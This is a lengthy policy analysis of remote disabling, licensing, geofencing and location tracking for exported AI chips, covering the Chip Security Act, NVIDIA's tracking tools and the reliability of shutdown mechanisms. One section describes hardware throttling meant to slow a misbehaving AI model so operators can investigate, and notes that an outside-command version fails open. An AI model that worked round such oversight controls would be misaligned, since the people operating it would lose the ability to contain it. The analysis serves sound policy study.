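The difficult cases are chips whose location is unclear. A congested network delays a chip's reply, which can make the chip look farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat such a chip as if it were in a restricted country. Otherwise a smuggler could escape the control by slowing the replies. But if chips stopped automatically, this policy would let a network fault disable a lawful data centre, particularly one near a restricted border. O'Gara and colleagues list false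 positives as an open research question. Another is how to handle chips that owners keep off the internet for security, since these cannot answer the servers.

Licensing could make geofencing less abrupt. CNAS suggests using location as evidence when deciding whether to issue a licence. The issuer could then ask an owner about an odd location reading before refusing to renew. The issuer would also control the switch, rather than whoever drew the boundary and ran the servers, as in an automatic geofence. Ansari expects software location checks to be possible soon, including on the H100, but judges that remote disabling needs more research.

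### Slowing AI work without stopping the chip

The other designs mainly restrain an unauthorised owner. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) instead deals with an AI model that misbehaves on a lawful owner's chip. Shutting down the chip would also stop any unrelated work on it, so Ma and Forzani looked for ways to slow only the AI.

Ma and Forzani propose four controls that restrict a chip's memory system. AI models constantly move data between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, so restricting that movement slows them sharply. The first control shrinks the cache, a fast store that the whole chip shares. The second delays requests to the cache, and the third limits how often it can respond. The fourth restricts access to the smaller memories beside the processing cores.

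Researchers tested the controls in a simulation of an A100 chip. The most effective ones cut performance by 80 percent, but each did so in only one stage of a model's operation. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by 80 percent and the writing of a reply by only 3 percent. Delaying requests to the cache mainly slowed the writing of a reply. Slowing both stages severely would therefore take at least two controls.

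Six programs for other purposes, including scientific computing and graphics, generally slowed much less. Disabling some of the processing cores, by contrast, slowed almost everything. Each memory control would add about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits or fewer, a negligible number on a modern chip. In the tests on prompt reading, performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 millionths of a second. (The paper says 50 milliseconds, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

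An 80 percent cut in the chip's speed would make a day's work take five days. That could give an operator time to investigate a misbehaving model. It would be less useful against a smuggler, who might make up the loss with five times as many chips. Under RAND's proposal to cut performance to 1 percent, the smuggler would need a hundred times as many. The simulations covered running AI models but not training them.

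Ma and Forzani do not specify who or what would trigger the slowdown. If a detector inside the chip triggered it, the control would be an interlock, but building the detector would require a better understanding of how AI models work. If an outside authority triggered it with a signed command, the control would be a remote disable. The chip would run at full speed until the command arrived, so the control would fail open if the connection broke.

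| Design | Switch holder | If contact is lost | Can existing chips use it? | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Regulator, though the maker controls the firmware | Stops or slows when the allowance runs out | Possibly, with a firmware update | None reported |
| Embedded off-switches | Whoever holds the keys chosen at manufacture | Stops when the allowance runs out or the chip restarts | No | None reported |
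| Guarantee processor | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Stops after a missed update | No | Early demonstration in 2024 |
| Geofencing | Whoever sets the boundary | Stops if the chip cannot prove its location | Perhaps the location check | None reported for the automatic stop |
| Dynamic throttling by outside command | Not specified | Keeps running at full speed | No | Simulation only |

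### Sharing the switch among several parties

Several proposals would require more than one party to authorise a chip, to reduce distrust of a single switch holder. The chip would hold a public key for each party and accept a licence only if enough parties had signed it. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, mainly so that someone who stole one key could not issue licences. CNAS would allow companies as well as governments to take part. Ansari compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

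The comparison is misleading for an expiring licence, because the signatures keep the chip running, so requiring more of them makes the chip easier to stop. Suppose nine governments hold keys. If all nine must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If six must sign, four must refuse, and if one signature is enough, all nine must refuse. But in that case, any one government could also license smuggled chips.

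A country that feared being cut off would want a low signature threshold and a key of its own. The United States would want a high threshold if its aim was to keep chips out of China. Sharing the switch would therefore not settle who controls it, but would give governments something more specific to negotiate. For a throttle that responds to a command, the effect is reversed, because requiring more signatures makes the chip harder to slow.

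Sharing the licence keys would also achieve little if one company could still replace the firmware that checks them, so the governments would have to share control of firmware updates too. No prototype exists, and Ansari lists other unsolved problems, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not respond.

### Readiness and timescale

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale. Some appear at more than one step because different versions are at different stages. The table shows the ratings most relevant to disabling a chip.

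| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Export controls; cloud companies cutting off customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software; a chip registry |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Hardware off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware; guarantee processors |
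| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Shared authorisation |

Ansari also rates the political prospects of remote disabling as speculative. Ansari seems to overlook the 2024 demonstration in the rating for guarantee processors, but that demonstration falls far short of a product that rival governments would trust. Dynamic throttling appeared after the survey.

The development and deployment times Ansari cites for controls built into hardware total five and a half to eight years. If companies began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers are adding chips without these controls to the stock.

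Petrie's firmware version could arrive much sooner but would be less secure. Petrie sees it as a temporary measure and would keep the same licence format, so that regulators could later move to stronger hardware without changing how they approve users. Physical attacks on chip security remain a concern for all these designs.

### Lennart Heim's case for caution

Lennart Heim, a researcher who supports governing AI through computing power, has also given reasons for caution about controls in chips. In a paper, he, Girish Sastry and others call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", according to Ansari. They also point out that developers can reach a given level of AI performance with less, cheaper and more decentralised computing each year. A control that takes until the 2030s to spread might therefore miss systems that would need a large, conspicuous data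 centre today.

An alternative that needs no new chip is to act through cloud companies, which can already suspend a customer or limit the computing they supply. Heim and co-authors call these measures "highly feasible" and "widely used". Four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power rent computing to others, so governments could reach many users through them. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a company that owns its chips does not need a provider.

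Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and that centralising control over computing could entrench inequalities of power. These risks are hardest to justify where a cloud company could close an account instead. A built-in control would add most for chips that foreign buyers own outright, but those buyers also have the most reason to fear a switch that someone else controls.

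## The Chip Security Act and the move from disabling to tracking

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was planning a bill to track exported AI chips and disable unlicensed ones. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), the bill would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring chips to show that they were where their export licences allowed, and preventing chips without a proper licence from starting up.

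Foster said that NVIDIA's chips already had much of the technology for tracking, and independent experts told Reuters the same. Two people with direct knowledge said Google was already tracking its own AI chips across its data centres for security. Foster accepted that preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be harder, and wanted to ask chipmakers how they would do it. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China both supported the effort, but they mentioned only location in their comments to Reuters.

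### The bill of May 2025

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act three days after the Reuters story. A House version followed on 15 May, according to the U.S. Congress record, with the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga as its sponsor and Foster as a co-sponsor. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required tracking straight away but only a study of anything stronger:

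1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.
2. Within a year, Commerce would assess further mechanisms together with the Defense Department. These included ways to check what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly.
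3. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years.

Modifying a chip's functionality could mean degrading its performance or stopping it with a kill switch, which is how the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reads the phrase. This text therefore left open Foster's idea of disabling chips. If the bill had passed quickly, Commerce could have required a disabling control by about mid-2028 without another vote in Congress.

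### China questions NVIDIA about the H20

The bill began to affect NVIDIA's business in China before it had reached a committee vote. NVIDIA's sales there were $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, 13 percent of its total. To keep selling in China under American export controls, it had designed a less powerful chip, the H20. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again.

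On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, the technology to locate NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either feature.

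In August the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) said that the American bill included "provisions for a remote kill switch". This exaggerated the bill, which required only a study, though the study could have led to a kill switch. China also had a commercial reason to encourage doubts about American chips, because it wanted its companies to buy domestic ones.

### NVIDIA's comparisons with phones and the Clipper chip

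On 5 August, less than a week after the summons, NVIDIA published a statement denying that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and arguing that they never should. The statement was addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing, because some American policymakers wanted the controls that Chinese officials feared.

NVIDIA rejects the "find my phone" feature as a model for a chip kill switch because the phone's owner controls that feature. The distinction holds for a switch controlled by a government or a chipmaker, but it does not rule out every control on a chip. Software that an owner installs to prove where a chip is would meet NVIDIA's criterion of owner control, and CNAS (2025) had recommended such software in June.

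The other comparison is with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it for telephones. It scrambled calls so that eavesdroppers could not understand them, but left a way in for the police:

1. Every Clipper chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy in two halves, each held by a different agency.
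2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, locked with the chip's own key.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect the two halves, unlock the block and listen to the call.

Clipper was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could unlock, and other encryption was available without a spare key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found that the receiving chip checked the block of data with a code only 16 bits long, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the other chip accepted a false one, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. The government had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

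NVIDIA argued that Clipper had created a central point of weakness and damaged trust in American technology. The comparison fits offline licensing quite well, because an outside body would again hold keys to other people's equipment. Anyone who stole or misused the keys could affect every chip, and foreign buyers would have a reason to buy elsewhere. Blaze's discovery adds a separate warning, that determined users could escape Clipper's control while honest users still had to trust whoever kept the keys.

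Clipper is a much weaker comparison for location verification than for remote disabling. A timed signal gives nobody a key to the owner's data or the power to stop the chip. It does reveal roughly where the chip is to someone else, which some owners may still dislike.

### How Congress softened the bill

The bill became more flexible that summer. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to timed signals. By the end of August, an amendment drafted for Huizenga (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had moved the deadline for location verification from 180 days to a year.

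On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case gave the bill new urgency. Before the United States exported advanced chips, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted "confidence that they don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

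The table compares the Senate bill with the committee's version, as Rehman describes it.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Location verification | "Reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Methods allowed | Any feasible technique for verifying location | About four options, including on-site audits and timed signals |
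| Who chooses | Commerce, but the technique must verify location | Commerce |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |

The committee's version no longer required any technology in the chip. An inspector with a list of serial numbers might be enough to satisfy it. Rehman points out that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a company could know when one was due and move equipment beforehand. In the case that CNAS described, smugglers staged a data centre in Malaysia to deceive inspectors. Rehman wants random inspections, as in nuclear arms control. Rehman also suspects that lobbying by the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but gives no evidence.

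In late June Huizenga offered a further version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It sets out four methods:

- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server;
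- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could require different methods in different regions or from different companies. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. The rule would cover only chips for AI data centres, and only outside the United States. The Act would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to a chip for location checks. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put too great a burden on American companies competing with foreign chipmakers.

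If a check failed to confirm a chip's location, the company would have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. It might then have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The chip would keep running throughout. Because the check fails open, a network fault would cause paperwork and perhaps an inspection, but no wrongful shutdown.

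### What the kill-switch clause does

The June text contains a clause that the 2025 Senate bill lacked. Under this clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully weaken the chip's cybersecurity.

Supporters have described this differently. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill does not call for a kill switch or geofencing, which is accurate. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an AI safety advocacy group, goes further and says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The wording does not support that claim. Congress is not ordering Commerce to require a kill switch, but the wording does not bar Commerce from requiring one. By contrast,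 when Congress wanted to stop NHTSA from mandating seat-belt interlocks in 1974, it took away the agency's power to do so.

It is therefore uncertain whether Commerce could use the Act to require a disabling control. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess improvements to the first set of mechanisms. The June text drops the 2025 references to modifying a chip's functionality and checking its workload, but Commerce could still examine "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A chipmaker would argue that the kill-switch clause shows Congress did not intend the Act to cover disabling, and a court might well agree.

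An equally important change is that Commerce would have had to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate under the 2025 bill, but "may" do so under the June text, and must give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. A Commerce secretary who did not want a fight with chipmakers could study stronger controls every year and never impose one.

### Objections to tracking

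The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, opposed the bill and doubted that the tracking requirement was feasible. That objection became much weaker in November 2026. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review investigation, reported that NVIDIA, the industry's largest company, had privately told Foster the requirement was technically feasible.

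CAIS Action Fund likewise says NVIDIA agrees that it can verify a chip's location with software. NVIDIA's agreement doesn't show whether every chipmaker could do the same, or how well the software would work against smugglers trying to defeat it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also argued that the mechanisms could add weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Supporters reply that timed signals use security features already in the chips, and that on-site audits would protect data centres kept off the internet by their owners. This answer is reasonable for a simple signal and reply, but it would be less convincing for the stronger mechanisms that Commerce was to study under the 2025 bill, because software that can stop a chip is a more valuable target than software that only helps measure its distance.

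The June text would let Commerce check a chip's ownership and location itself, and keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. CAIS Action Fund describes only part of this arrangement when it says that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips were.

### How delay shows where a chip is

GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and rated timing the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip's reply proves its identity.

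Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds:

- greatest possible round trip: 10 × 300 = 3,000 kilometres
- greatest possible distance to the chip: 3,000 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

The chip cannot be in China, because it is at most 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The chip is probably much closer to Singapore than 1,500 kilometres, because signals move more slowly through optical fibre than light does in a vacuum and seldom take a straight route.

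A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, unless someone has copied the chip's secret key to a computer nearby. A slow reply is ambiguous because network congestion can also cause delay. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Singapore on a congested network, or it could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China. Repeating the test helps, because congestion varies and only the fastest reply counts. Using more servers also helps.

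Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a chip's general location, down to the country. Kohls and colleagues (2022) did somewhat better in research on delay measurements, with a median error under 100 kilometres. Either level of accuracy would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but an error of that size could matter in a place like Hong Kong or northern Vietnam. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated the technique on NVIDIA's H100. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the drunk-driving mandate for cars, published Dorsey's commentary in favour of the Act.

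The fullest assessment comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2026 its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined whether five kinds of method, from video inspections to geolocation, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four standards. Inventory software and inspections by video or mail did not meet the security standard.

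The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that qualified. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still said that timed signals have "serious limitations" and saw inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Based on these findings, letting a company vouch for its own chips looks like the weakest method the Act names.

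### What tracking could find

According to Tavenner, the more than 450,000 chips estimated to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025 amount to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) instead measures smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply it. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

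Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the bottom of Epoch AI's range assumes that almost all smuggling has come to light. The higher estimates assume that more has gone undetected. Location checks would help to show how much, because companies would have to account for chips that nobody is currently looking for. Fist said BIS has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. With location checks, it could set aside the chips shown to be in the right country and concentrate on the rest.

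Location checks would do little about the chips already in China. The June text applies to a chip when somebody exports it or transfers it abroad, and smugglers will not declare their transfers. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and those chips would correctly report that they were in Malaysia. The government addressed remote use in a separate rule on 16 November 2026, which bars China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy. The rule also requires an export licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

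### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced its own tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for data-centre operators. It showed how their chips were performing and could indicate where they were. NVIDIA again said that its chips contained no kill switch. The tool was consistent with the company's statement of the previous August because customers chose whether to install the software and ran it themselves.

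On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made a chip-verification tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that BIS can use its records in audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and created the post of chief compliance officer.

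NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the next day to answer questions about chips reaching China, so the company had an obvious reason to show it was acting. It also had less to lose in China than it did in 2025. By December 2026 it was telling investors not to expect revenue from there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

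The new requirement makes the tool mandatory for these customers, though it does not let NVIDIA disable their chips remotely. For them, the tool no longer meets the standard NVIDIA set when it rejected the comparison to phones, which was that such a feature should be optional. Neoclouds accept the tool as a condition of doing business, much as subprime borrowers accept a starter-interrupt device, though the consequences of a mistake are far milder for neoclouds.

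The requirement also does not apply to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, but did not get a number. Huang denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and investigators have not yet established what NVIDIA as a company knew. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) adds that NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers. Compulsory tracking of cloud companies might have exposed the problem sooner. However, the requirement relies on the seller to notice diversion, and Chris McGuire, who wrote the article,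 thinks the hearings showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. By mid-July 2026, they were moving to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, a plan Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of NVIDIA's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

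House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three bills, but still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Scott approved on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a "significant endorsement". Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

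On 5 December the Council on Foreign Relations said the measures were likely to pass by the end of the year. Congress had not voted on the combined bill, and its text was due within days, so the kill-switch clause could still change. If the June wording becomes law this month, Commerce must issue its tracking rule by December 2027 and complete its first study of stronger mechanisms by December 2028. Any requirement that results from that study could come as late as December 2030.

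### A lasting compromise or a first step

Some opponents expect tracking to lead to disabling. They can point to Foster's original plan, which included both, and to the 2025 bill, under which a study could have led to a requirement. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that location checks "could unlock new governance mechanisms", and CNAS has proposed using a chip's location to decide whether to renew its licence to run. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for some customers in under a year. Phones followed a similar path. Carriers first blacklisted stolen handsets, and manufacturers added locks when that failed.

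Others have good reason to expect the debate to settle on tracking. The Chip Security Act won a unanimous committee vote after it became more flexible, and many of its supporters have publicly rejected kill switches, so asking for one later would be awkward. American regulators set a precedent with drones, for which they required an identifying signal but never geofencing.

Tracking also requires much less of a chip than disabling does. The chip must be able to send a signed reply, but it doesn't need a meter, a licence check or a circuit that stops it from working. Commerce could not turn a location check into a kill switch by changing its rules alone, because engineers would have to build those missing parts and owners would have to install them.

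Pressure to require remote disabling will probably depend on what tracking reveals. If diverted chips mostly turn up in countries where American officials can investigate, BIS can pursue the sellers and cut off their supply. If BIS learns that tens of thousands are running in China, it will have no way to recover them, and the case for remote disabling will become stronger. But the requirement would not affect those chips, because it would apply only to new exports, most of which go to lawful buyers.

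## Reliability and liability: wrongful shutdowns in guns, cars and data centres

If a gun wrongly stays locked during a break-in, its owner has only seconds to respond and could be killed. A sober driver whose car will not start usually has to pay for a taxi or misses part of a shift. Most exported AI chips go to lawful buyers, so nearly all the chips with a disabling control would be ones that it should leave running. The harm from wrongly stopping a chip depends on what the chip is doing. If it is training an AI model, some computing time is lost, but the work can resume from a saved copy. If it is running a hospital's software, a patient could be harmed unless another chip takes over.

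### One wrongful lock among 100,000 chips

A large training run can use 100,000 chips working in step, so one stopped chip can hold up all the others. Suppose each chip has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking on any given day, independently of the rest:

- chance that no chip locks that day: (1 − 0.000001)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 0.905
- chance that at least one locks: 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or about 9.5 percent

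Wrongful locks would therefore interrupt the job about once every ten days, far less often than ordinary faults do. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. At 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, so the locks would add one interruption to every 800 caused by ordinary faults.

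The paper calls the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, but a lower figure would not change the conclusion. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server has eight GPUs, that rate would mean about 29 interruptions a day on 100,000 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, reports that training Meta's earlier Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs led to 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about eight a day.

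Engineers cope by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state. When a GPU fails, they usually stop all of them, swap in a spare and restart from the last checkpoint. This works well on smaller clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, however, each restart takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by dividing the GPUs into groups and restarting only the group with the fault. The same method would confine the disruption from a wrongful lock to the affected group.

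The table shows how a less reliable lock would affect a 100,000-chip job, assuming ten minutes for each restart.

| Daily chance that a chip wrongly locks | Locks per day | Days with at least one lock | Training time lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 minute |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Almost all | 100 minutes |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, because no such lock is in use. The embedded off-switch, which spreads thousands of small locks across each chip, would have to be extremely reliable because, as Petrie points out, one broken part makes the chip's whole computation faulty. To meet the one-in-a-million rate, a chip with 10,000 locks would need each lock to fail no more than once in 10 billion days.

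A lock that corrupted results without reporting an error would also be hard to find. On the 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but some investigations took days.

The reliability objection is much weaker for AI training than for guns, provided that chips lock one at a time and the lock reports each shutdown.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

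A faulty update or an unreachable licence server could stop every chip at once, which the calculation above rules out by assuming that chips fail independently. The best-measured example of a shared failure comes from CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software watches businesses' computers for attacks. Falcon is not a disabling control, but like a licence check in firmware, it runs at a deep level of the machine and accepts updates from its maker. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

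1. In February 2024 the company added a detection feature whose definition called for 21 inputs. The software supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the last input, so nobody noticed that it was missing.
3. On 19 July an update told the software to check that input. The software tried to read data that was not there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once without trying it on a few first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines, which Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put at less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the update did not repair them, because technicians needed direct access to each one. About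 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

Parametrix (2024), a cloud-monitoring and insurance company, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.9 billion.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on hospitals by repeatedly testing whether their internet services responded. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans and health records. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days. The method cannot show whether patients were harmed or whether staff found workarounds.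 Some of the failures may have been unrelated to the outage, but probably few, because in one of the two sets of tests failures rose from an average of six a day to 128 on the day of the outage.

Training runs would tolerate a shared failure better than hospitals did. If a licensing fault stopped a 100,000-chip cluster for one day every ten years, training would lose that day. Isolated locks at the one-in-a-million rate would stop it for longer, about two and a half days over the same period, in ten-minute stalls. For a service that patients or passengers depend on, the shared failure is worse. Its operator can switch to spare chips when one locks, without anyone noticing, but a licensing fault would also stop any spares that need the same licence.

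A mandate could make this worse. Businesses were free to choose Falcon or a rival product, and those that had chosen a rival kept working on 19 July. If every new AI chip had to get its licence from one issuer, a failure at that issuer could affect all of them.

### Expired licences and failed permission checks

Several outages have come from software that checks whether something has permission to run. VMware makes software that divides servers into "virtual machines". On 12 August 2008, its customers found that these machines would not start. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) explains that its engineers had mistakenly left an expiry date in the released version. The software checked the date only at start-up, so machines already running kept working, according to bit-tech's *VMware bug keeps servers down*.

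Until a patch was ready, customers could start their machines by setting the server's clock back, although this risked breaking databases and mail servers. A chip control aimed at smugglers could not allow this workaround, because smugglers could use it too.

In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for customers of O2, a British phone company. ITPro's *O2 outage* puts the number of customers affected at 32 million. SoftBank in Japan used the same software and also had an outage. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) adds that the British failure affected some National Health Service trusts.

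Google's outage of 12 June 2025 resembles a failure of central licensing even more closely. Google's cloud service checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the checking software. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had bypassed the faulty check within 40. One large region still took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the checking software restarted everywhere at once and overloaded the database it relied on.

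Chips that lose their licences in a power cut could cause a similar rush. Under Petrie's embedded design, every lock needs a new licence after a restart, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would need a billion licences. A service built to issue 20 billion licences a day, enough for a million such chips in ordinary use, would take 72 minutes to issue them, even if it served nobody else. Petrie also suggests circuits that cancel a lock's allowance when they detect a voltage glitch, since attackers can use glitches to skip security checks. A fault in the power supply might set off many of these circuits at once.

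Backup equipment helps only if it does not share the fault. On 19 October 2026 several Google data halls lost power after a control system detected voltage on a disconnected supply line. Google Cloud reports that the standby controller ran the same logic as the active one, so it gave no protection. Two licence servers running the same software could also fail together. Using separate keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage from losing a key, but would not help if all the batches relied on one faulty server.

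### What safeguards cost in enforcement

A phone can recognise an emergency number and let the call through, as California's law permits, but a chip has no comparable way to detect that its work is urgent. Cloud companies also move customers between chips, so a licence issuer may not know that a particular chip is serving a hospital. Exempting chips registered to hospitals would help, but a smuggler able to set up a fake data centre could probably get the exemption by posing as a clinic.

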